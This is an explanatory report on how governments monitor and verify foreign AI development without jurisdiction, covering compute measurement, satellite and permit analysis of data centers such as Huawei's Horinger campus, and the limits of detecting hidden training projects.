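# Monitoring foreign AI development by governments without jurisdiction over it

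## What does it mean to monitor AI development abroad?

Monitoring foreign AI development is a government's effort to learn what companies, laboratories and other states are building where its own law does not reach. At home, a regulator that wants to know how a developer trained a model can demand documents, inspect the premises and fine the developer if it refuses. A foreign government can do none of these things unless the developer's home state consents or the developer sells into the foreign government's market, where it can threaten to withhold access. It lacks jurisdiction, the legal power to make and enforce rules over people, companies and facilities in a territory. The United States and China host much of the most advanced work, so most governments lack jurisdiction over nearly all of it, and neither Washington nor Beijing has jurisdiction over the other's share.

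### Monitoring, verification and regulation

Monitoring means gathering information about AI development, with or without the consent of those being observed. A government can monitor even a country that has promised it nothing. Verification means checking whether a specific claim or commitment is true, such as a claim that a particular data center serves only a hospital network or that nobody in the country is training a model above an agreed size. Regulation means setting rules and penalizing those who break them.

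Publications on the subject differ on where monitoring ends and verification begins. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance, including much of what others call reporting or monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as one that gives a party more confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* uses the term more broadly, to include checking claims about a training run or a safety test whether or not they are made under a treaty. This report separates monitoring from verification because a government often has to watch a foreign developer that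 has made no commitment to it.

Verification also does not include enforcement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the nuclear precedent, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. A government without jurisdiction may prove that a foreign laboratory has broken a promise and still be able to respond only through foreign policy, such as by imposing sanctions or export controls or withdrawing its own commitments.

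### Correct and complete declarations

Suppose a state reports that it has ten large AI data centers and describes what each one does. The report is correct if every entry is true, and complete if the state has no other large AI data centers. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the listed sites and comparing what they find with the report. Checking completeness requires searching the whole country for unreported data centers, and finding none does not prove that none exist.

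The distinction comes from nuclear inspection. The IAEA used to concentrate on material at the sites that states had declared to it, but its emphasis shifted after it uncovered a covert weapons program in Iraq in 1991 (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021). According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency began a program in 1993 to get better at checking that declarations were complete as well as correct, and this led in 1997 to a model protocol giving inspectors additional legal authority. Even so, according to an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, the agency cannot deal effectively with completeness without a high level of cooperation from the state concerned. This precedent is discouraging for a government whose target does not want to cooperate.

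Baker and colleagues apply the idea to AI. For activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, they ask a verifier to establish four things: that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared data centers did no other large work, and that no undeclared clusters of chips exist elsewhere. A declaration can therefore list every data center and still be incomplete, because it may omit work done inside them. It can also accurately describe work that breaks the rules, if the developer hopes that nobody will notice. Baker and colleagues think the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheater will choose the violation least likely to be detected, though they acknowledge that someone might instead spread small violations across several checks.

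### Rivals, allies and dependents

How much monitoring a government can do depends on its relationship with the country it is watching. Rivals, chiefly the United States and China, have satellites and intelligence services but cannot count on each other's help. Each also has reason to fear openness. Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security trade-off, in which the information that would prove a state's compliance may also make it less secure.

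When a regulator monitors companies in an allied country, the difficulty is getting evidence, not finding data centers. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, deals largely with American developers, who have a reason to answer its letters because they want European customers. But the records and staff that could show how a developer trained and tested a model are in another country, whose government may take the developer's side. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST's official description of the US Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among the center's tasks. Although other governments want to monitor American AI development, the United States also monitors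 development abroad, and the same document directs the center to assess the systems of America's adversaries.

Other states are smaller and depend on both powers for models, and often for the chips and cloud services that run them. Such a state may have neither an intelligence service capable of this monitoring nor a market large enough to bargain with. It can test the models that developers release, but otherwise it relies largely on published research and on what larger governments choose to share, so it must judge reports from parties with a stake in what it concludes. Some smaller states also host data centers for foreign tenants. They have jurisdiction over the building and its operator, but perhaps not over a developer who rents the machines from abroad.

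### What there is to observe

*Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reduces monitoring to tracking where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. A slightly finer division is useful because different parties hold the information.

| Object | What an outside government would want to know | Where the information lies |
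|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number, type and owner | Records of makers, sellers and customs offices |
| Data centers | Location, size and tenants | The site itself, permits, company statements |
| Workloads | Whether the chips are training or running a model, and for whom | Operators' logs and the machines |
| Released models | Abilities, weaknesses and origin | The model, or the developer's service |
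| Unreleased models | Whether they exist and what they can do | The developer's staff and machines |
| People and research | Who is working on what, and by which methods | Publications, hiring, insiders |

The next row is hard to infer from the one before it. Baker and colleagues note that locating a data center is still far from determining what happens in it, and that examining public products would miss whatever a developer keeps for internal or military use.

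### Compute and its units

The first three rows of the table concern compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, and the chips that supply it. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series, is a processor specialized for the arithmetic inside AI models. Developers link thousands of them in a data center to train and run models. During training, the chips process a large body of data and gradually adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, over weeks or months. Running the model, called inference, means using the trained model to answer questions or perform tasks. A single answer takes little compute, but a service with millions of users can fill data centers of its own.

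A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training runs of that year's most powerful systems at about 10²⁵ FLOP. A law or treaty can set a compute threshold, a total above which its rules apply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI. Four of them set a ceiling on training runs, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

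Chips differ in speed, so observers convert a mixed stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes the calculation in its *Methodology*. It divides the chips' combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in training, by the peak speed of a single H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁵ operations in just under six days. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, so a few weeks is a more realistic guess.

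Electricity use is another measure of size, and an outsider can sometimes estimate it without knowing which chips are inside. 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW), the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use. Epoch AI equates a 1,000 MW site with around a million American homes, so 10 MW would equal the demand of about 10,000 homes.

The conversion between chips and power is rough. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them would draw up to 7 MW. Epoch AI estimates, from the specifications of a newer Nvidia system, that servers, networking, cooling and losses bring a site's peak demand to 2.44 times that of the chips alone, or about 17 MW in this case. The data centers Epoch AI covers typically average 60–80% of capacity, so the ordinary draw would be 10 to 14 MW. Newer chips do more work per watt, which reduces the power needed for the same computing capacity. The Decoder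 reported an Epoch AI estimate from January 2026 of 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, needing over 10,000 MW, or roughly 7 MW for every 10,000.

Most proposals for monitoring AI start with compute, though AI also depends on data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons. Large-scale compute is detectable, because it takes thousands of chips and a lot of power. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to sell a chip, while anyone with a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can make another. It is quantifiable, in the units above. Its supply chain is concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board attributes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips to one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Electricity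 is also detectable, but as Baker and colleagues note, it has too many other uses for an observer to account for all of it, and data and algorithms are hard to detect because they take up hardly any space.

A government can estimate how large an AI effort a rival could be making by counting its chips, but the count doesn't show what the rival's models can do or what the effort is for. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so the same amount of compute can produce more capable models each year, and a compute threshold that catches dangerous projects today may miss them later. A developer can also rent chips in a third country, which a count of the chips in its own country would miss.

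### Four routes to the information

Unilateral observation is monitoring that a state can do without anyone's permission. It draws on informants, public documents, and national technical means, which are a state's own tools for observing another, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Harack and colleagues expect it to reveal another state's activities in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power, and to expose gaps in a declaration. They do not expect even good espionage to provide reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centers.

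A government can monitor AI development abroad by testing the models produced there. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the government can run it on its own machines for as long as it likes. A closed model is available only through the developer's service, if at all, so the tester depends on the developer to keep providing access. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognize the tester and doctor the answers.

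Governments can monitor foreign AI developers through supply-chain records. A government with no authority over a foreign developer may still have authority over the company that sells it chips, cloud services or software, and can require that company to keep records and ask questions. Wasil and colleagues suggest checks on AI hardware similar to those in the US State Department's Blue Lantern program, in which officials check the parties to an arms export before granting the license, before shipment and again after delivery. This approach works only to the extent that the foreign developer needs the supplier.

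Access by agreement covers inspections, interviews with staff and monitoring devices that the observed state allows into its data centers. It is the most direct way to learn about workloads and unreleased models, but also the hardest to obtain. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often substitute for technology, because inspectors on site may be able to check a claim in person when no instrument yet exists to check it remotely.

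Governments learn more by combining these routes than by relying on any one of them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA compares what a state reports, what inspectors collect in the field, and all other information, from news articles to tips from other states. Krawec credits this constant cross-checking with making the system work. A government monitoring foreign AI today has plenty of the third kind of information and some voluntary reporting by companies, but it gets inspection data only where the other side agrees.

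Several kinds of government office monitor AI development abroad. Intelligence agencies cover what is secret. Export-control offices, such as the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, license chip sales and learn about the buyers by doing so. AI safety and security institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISSI in the United States, test models. CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported, and later took its present name. It leads unclassified evaluations and, according to NIST, coordinates with the Defense Department and the intelligence community. It works with American developers through voluntary agreements, whereas the EU AI Office has statutory authority. Krawec considers compulsory inventories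 of data-center hardware a distant prospect because AI has no counterpart to the IAEA and no international body has the power to demand them.

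## What do satellites, power use and public records reveal about foreign data centers?

A government can start measuring another country's AI capacity by looking for large AI data centers, which are conspicuous and which most owners don't try to hide. The chips are packed so closely that they need far more cooling than ordinary servers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in other kinds of data centers. The cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it.

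Epoch AI runs the best-known public project of this kind, Frontier Data Centers, a directory of sites with estimates of each one's power and computing capacity. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, uses satellite images to track 93 large "AI factories" that companies are building or expanding, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. A state without its own satellites can buy sharp images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus, or get coarser ones free from the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites.

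### Finding a site and dating its construction

Epoch AI usually learns of sites from company announcements, news stories, databases and social media posts, then looks for them in overhead images. After its analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for part of a Meta data center in the New Albany Business Park, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

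A warehouse can have much the same shape as a data center, so analysts look for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. American substations stand in the open, but Chinese ones are often inside a plain rectangular building and identifiable only by the cables coming out of it.

Sentinel-2 images are too coarse to show a cooling fan, but they are taken often enough for an analyst to see when the land was bare, when the walls went up and when the roof went on. Counting fans requires commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimeters per pixel or finer. Epoch AI sometimes adds video and thermal images from drones, which help to show whether a site is running. A foreign government can't rely on drones, because a state can refuse access to its airspace, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

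Public records provide details that satellite images don't show. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit gives their number and size. Owners often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity is a clue to the site's peak demand. That clue is becoming less reliable because many of the largest new sites install much less backup power. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Tax agreements, grid operators' notices and company reports add further details. For the OpenAI and Oracle data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI collected six estimates of the power of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

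Permits are most useful for learning what a company plans to build, and satellite images for seeing what is there now. A company can shrink, delay or abandon a project after getting permission, as Microsoft did when it paused the second phase of a Wisconsin site in January 2025.

### From cooling equipment to chips

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the servers can draw. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and width of its fans, and the floor space it covers. Two formulas then turn cooling into power:

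IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is what the servers and network equipment draw at full load. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence.

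For example, one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven visible cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which equals 211.7 MW using the industry's standard conversions.

The cooling overhead must be between 1 and the PUE of 1.2, so the IT power is between 175 and 210 MW. An overhead of 1.1 would make the IT power 191 MW, but not all of that reaches the AI chips. When Epoch AI lacks specifications for a server, it assumes that IT power is 1.74 times the power of the chips alone, which here leaves 110 MW for the chips. If they were all H100s, at 700 watts each, the building would hold about 157,000.

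If the analyst instead knew only that the building could draw 230 MW in total, a PUE of 1.2 would mean that about 48% of the power reaches the chips, and the estimate would again be 157,000 chips. A PUE of 1.4 would lower the share to 41% and the estimate to 135,000.

The type of chip makes a larger difference. Google mostly uses its own chips, called TPUs, but overhead images can't show which chips a building contains. Unless the owner has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the company was acquiring shortly before the building opened. Three entries in its directory, *Colossus 2*, *Google Omaha* and *Huawei Horinger*, show how much this inference matters. The last two columns below come from dividing each site's computing capacity by its IT power.

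| Site | Chips, as estimated | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | A 191 MW building at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 | 225,000 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | Four types of TPU | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 | 160,000 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 | 91,000 |

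The same building could therefore hold 91,000 or 225,000 H100-equivalents, depending on whose chips it contains. The ratio of computing capacity to power also changes over time at a single site. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the Omaha site's power will rise by two-thirds while its computing capacity grows four and a half times, presumably as Google installs newer chips.

### How large the errors are, and how much is missing

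Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be double or half what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimate was almost exact. In other cases, the predictions fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate from a known number of chips. These results slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted it to fit the reference data. Overall, Epoch AI judges that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time.

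Misreading an image can throw off a power estimate by more than the usual error of Epoch AI's cooling model. Analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible figure for a building of that size. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious external fans, even though such a building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

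Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI had located the sites of 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September, across 86 sites, and 46% on December 3. Part of the jump may come from the switch from counting chips to measuring computing capacity, which gives more weight to sites with newer chips. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 30% to 79%, because the world total is itself an estimate.

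Most of what is missing from Epoch AI's directory is probably not secret. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them, far more than it could trace to a particular building. Many data centers below 100 MW get little news coverage, and together they could hold a significant amount of compute. Most of the directory's entries are in the United States, though Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to offset this imbalance.

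### Huawei's site at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI applied the method to a campus that Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, is building at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the north zone from their estimate because its roofs have too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. In the other two zones they found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment, and their model put the combined IT capacity at 286 MW. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two cross-checks from the study: a substation rated at 304 MW and backup generators totaling 230 MW.

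The images also showed signs that three of the buildings were running. Some cooling tower fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when something moves between a satellite's recording of one color and the next. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a tower, and another showed cars parked outside. The first building was running by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August. For the fourth, Epoch AI relied on a local government announcement in September that the building had completed its acceptance filing, and allowed three more months for Huawei to install the servers.

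All the details about the chips are inferred. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus uses a type of server meant for training and running large models. Cottier and Bye concluded that the three working buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, based on estimates of Huawei's sales and an assumed four months between sale and use. They count each 910C as 0.76 of an H100, using Huawei's disclosures. They estimate the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

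The estimate also depends on how many of the racks contain servers. Epoch AI multiplied the buildings' capacity by 76%, the reported occupancy rate for data centers in the whole Horinger district. This lowers the figure for the four buildings from 286 MW to about 217 MW, and the three in operation account for 170 MW of that. If Huawei had filled every rack, the three operating buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

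Cottier and Bye compared this with Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data center in the world. The study's headline figure is that Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity (81,000 divided by 1,112,000). Horinger has 18% of the American site's IT power and gets about 40% as much computing from each megawatt. The 40% figure agrees with an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Xataka, that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient. Even at the top of its confidence interval, Horinger would have only 13% of Colossus 2's capacity, so the gap is large despite the uncertainty about chips.

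The 7% figure compares two sites, and a country with many medium-sized data centers could have a lot of compute without having the largest site. Horinger may not be China's largest, since Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents at another site in Inner Mongolia.

### What the outside of a building does not show

At that second site, Epoch AI lists the Chinese internet company ByteDance as only "possibly" the owner and user of the chips. VNET, which runs the campus, has described it as meant for large language models, but that description doesn't establish whose models they are. Even when the chips' owner is known, their user may not be. Google owns the chips in Omaha, but Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as a speculative user. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and the terms for a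 particular building are often secret.

An analyst can't tell from a satellite photograph whether a data center's chips are training a model or serving customers. Detailed measurements of the site's power draw might help, but the photograph doesn't provide them. Outsiders usually learn what a site is for from human sources. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia for inference, with no current plan to train on them. Satellite images could eventually confirm that the building exists and has enough cooling for that many chips, but not that DeepSeek had kept to its plan. There is even less evidence for a 1,000 MW site where another Chinese developer, Z.ai, is said to train its models. Tom's Hardware traced that report to a single unnamed person who didn't name the chip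 supplier, and the publication guessed that it was Huawei based on Z.ai's earlier work.

Moving fans show that a data center is on, but not whether it is running at half its capacity or close to all of it. Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* describes a Harvard-led study that used satellite images to list 403 very large American data centers. Its estimate of their annual electricity use ranged from 68 to 99 terawatt-hours, depending on the assumed level of activity.

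The problem is worse for a whole country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many chips would be needed to run the AI services that people in China use. The minimum is 558,000 H100-equivalents, but the article assumes that only 20% of the country's chips are busy at any moment, which raises the total to 2.8 million. The total would be 1.9 million if 30% were busy and 5.6 million if 10% were. The 2.8 million estimate is close to a colleague's separate count of about 2.7 million, based on chip shipments and other supplies, but the author concedes that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

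### Public records in the United States and China

Satellites can photograph data centers equally well in the United States and China, but public records reveal less about those in China. Many American local governments post permits online, and listed American companies must publish annual reports (Form 10-K) with details of their spending and leases. In China, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), the biggest data center tenant files no 10-K, several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most primary sources are in Chinese. Published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

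Official totals don't resolve the disagreement because they aren't comparable with foreign estimates. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to different standards of measurement. A 6,000-fold discrepancy is much more likely to come from incompatible ways of counting than from hidden machines.

Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?*, a commentary in a state-run newspaper, calls the buildup "far from opaque". It cites a China Telecom tender for an estimated 5,248 AI servers, with public technical requirements, and says many Chinese companies publish such notices. This is partly true, and local officials also publicize their projects. China Daily cites Horinger's administrative committee on the arrival of Huawei Cloud, China Mobile and others, and Epoch AI could date one of Huawei's buildings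 partly because a local government announced its progress. But the commentary also offers procurement notices as an answer to claims that Chinese companies use smuggled American chips, and purchases of smuggled chips would not appear in public tenders.

A determined reader can recover a lot. Everlyn and two colleagues at the firm SemiAnalysis mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities belonging to over 60 operators. The facilities' total capacity for all purposes is more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts expected in the United States by the end of 2026. But such work takes money and people who read Chinese, and the results may not be public. SemiAnalysis sells its data center model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

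US public records on data centers' power use are also incomplete. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* reports that operators are reluctant to disclose how much electricity each site uses and that no federal system tracks it. The Virginia sites in the Harvard-led study accounted for about 15% of the state's electricity sales, while the state's largest utility put data centers' share of its own sales at 28%. On November 27, 2026, the US Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of every data center of 1 MW or more, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The survey would replace estimates with figures for each facility, but foreign analysts would see only what the agency chose to publish.

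The asymmetry matters most for sites that haven't been built yet. A Chinese analyst can read an American permit application and learn how many buildings a company plans to put up, sometimes before it has cleared the land. An American analyst looking at China often has to wait until construction starts to find a site, and until the cooling equipment arrives to estimate how much power it will use. The United States can measure China's large existing sites about as well as China can measure America's, but it gets less warning of new ones and knows less about who will use them. It is also more likely to underestimate China's capacity because records are missing.

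Beijing could further limit what outsiders can see by telling local officials to stop publicizing their projects. Washington would find this harder because state and local authorities issue most American permits and publish them for their own residents.

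## Could a government hide a large AI project?

Most of the data centers that analysts have found belong to owners who don't try to hide them, but a government that wanted to break an AI agreement or surprise a rival would. Koopmanschap and Barten tried to work out how small a project would have to be for other governments to miss it. They divide enforcing an AI agreement into three jobs: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure newly made chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as projects get smaller, because the other two jobs concern chips that a monitor already knows about.

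One analysis concludes that if a state doesn't try to hide its data centers, outsiders can detect most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW. Below that size, the chances of detection drop sharply. If the state does try to hide them, the analysis can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although it suggests that 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

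### Why small data centers don't stand out

The limit of about 10 MW comes from the cooling equipment, which changes with the size of the site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
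| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Cooling towers like those at large data centers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. But 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square meters, and a row of tall towers beside a building that small is odd enough for an analyst to notice. A site with 1,000 chips has the same equipment as a hospital, and one with 100 chips has nothing on the outside to attract attention.

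Smaller sites also have more lookalikes. Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, with 70% confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An intelligence agency could examine every data center above 10 MW, but hardly every one above 0.1 MW. Both estimates are probably too low because they miss some Chinese sites and some that companies run for themselves.

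Electricity records also don't prove that a customer is training AI. A utility can see a steady 10 MW load, but the customer could be a data center, a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, all of which have unusually steady demand from day to night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. To get grid data, a foreign government would need the utility's cooperation or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, espionage.

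Analysts detect heat rather than computing, so the amount of compute a government could hide depends on the chips it uses. Epoch AI's estimates for two sites imply that the servers for 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 8.5 MW with the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 and 21 MW with the Huawei chips at Horinger. A secret Chinese project that used domestic chips would therefore be easier to spot than an American one with the same computing capacity.

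The 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, for which Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this shows that detection works at 10 MW, but not where it stops working. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that they don't disclose. The upper end of the range, for sites that a state deliberately hides, rests on even less evidence.

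### What the chip count rules out

Counting chips gives a separate limit on the size of a secret project. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million frontier AI chips to an owner and counted about 4.5 million others. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

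This bound is loose, because a million H100s would have nearly the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The count therefore rules out only a secret project on the scale of the largest public ones. The count also doesn't show that anyone is hiding a million chips. A chip may have no known owner because a small company bought it and had no reason to announce the purchase, and the missing chips are probably spread among many such buyers.

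Another weakness of the bound is that a hidden site could use chips whose owner is known. A state could ask a large company to supply part of its declared stock, and the count of owners would not change. National totals are too uncertain to reveal the transfer. A secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would hold between 2% and 5% of China's stock, and ChinaTalk's high estimate of that stock is about three times its low estimate.

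An agreement could at least stop the number of unaccounted-for chips from growing. If monitors tracked every new chip from the factory to a declared facility, they would need to search only for chips made before the agreement began.

### What a hidden site could train

In 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, an H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, half the 8-bit speed used to define an H100-equivalent. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that peak. Over 116 days, or about 10⁷ seconds, a site with 10,000 H100s would perform:

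10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10⁷ = 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about four times Wasil and colleagues' estimate for the largest training runs of 2024. The site would be at the limit of what satellites can detect.

Whether the run would break an agreement depends on the agreement's compute ceiling. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a ceiling on training compute, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The example run would use 40 times the lowest ceiling but only 4% of the highest. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach each ceiling, again at 40% of peak speed.

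| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

A violator would need about 79,000 H100s to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP within a year. Other governments would very probably find a site of that size if its owner didn't hide it, and would have a reasonable chance of finding it even if the owner did. Exceeding a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 800 H100s, and exceeding 10²⁴ about 80, so governments couldn't enforce limits that low by searching for buildings.

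The proposal with the 10²⁴ ceiling, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, relies instead on gathering chips into monitored facilities, with monitoring for groups as small as 16 H100s. The two proposals with a 10²⁷ ceiling also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second. Those caps equal the peak 16-bit speed of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, which happen to be the two ends of the range where a determined state might escape detection.

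### Combining several methods

Wasil and colleagues accept that every detection method has gaps and suggest using several at once, so that one may catch what another misses. If three methods each have a 50% chance of missing a hidden site, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). With five such methods, it falls to about 3%.

The result is much worse if the methods tend to fail on the same sites. Suppose half of all hidden sites are well hidden, so that each method misses 80% of them, and half are poorly hidden, so that each method misses 20%. Each method still misses half of all sites on average, but 26% of sites escape all three methods, and 16% would escape even five. Most of the sites that escape are well hidden, and those are probably the ones a government most wants to find.

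Several detection methods can fail together, and one reason is that a site is small. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power records as independent, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of electricity. But by their own figures, both signals weaken as a site gets smaller. A small site also leaves less of a paper trail, because it has fewer employees and a lower public profile. A state that is good at keeping secrets will also tend to weaken several signals at once.

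Extra methods also produce extra false alarms. Suppose an agency searches 20,000 buildings using two independent methods, each of which detects half of all hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings. If the agency investigates every building that either method flags, it will miss a quarter of the hidden sites and have to check about 400 ordinary buildings. If it investigates only the buildings that both methods flag, it will have to check only about two ordinary buildings but will miss three-quarters of the hidden sites. A government with plenty of analysts can use the first policy, but one that must persuade other countries before it acts may need something closer to the second.

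### Human sources and signals intelligence

Of the six main layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe, three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. They treat satellite images and public information only as supplements. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

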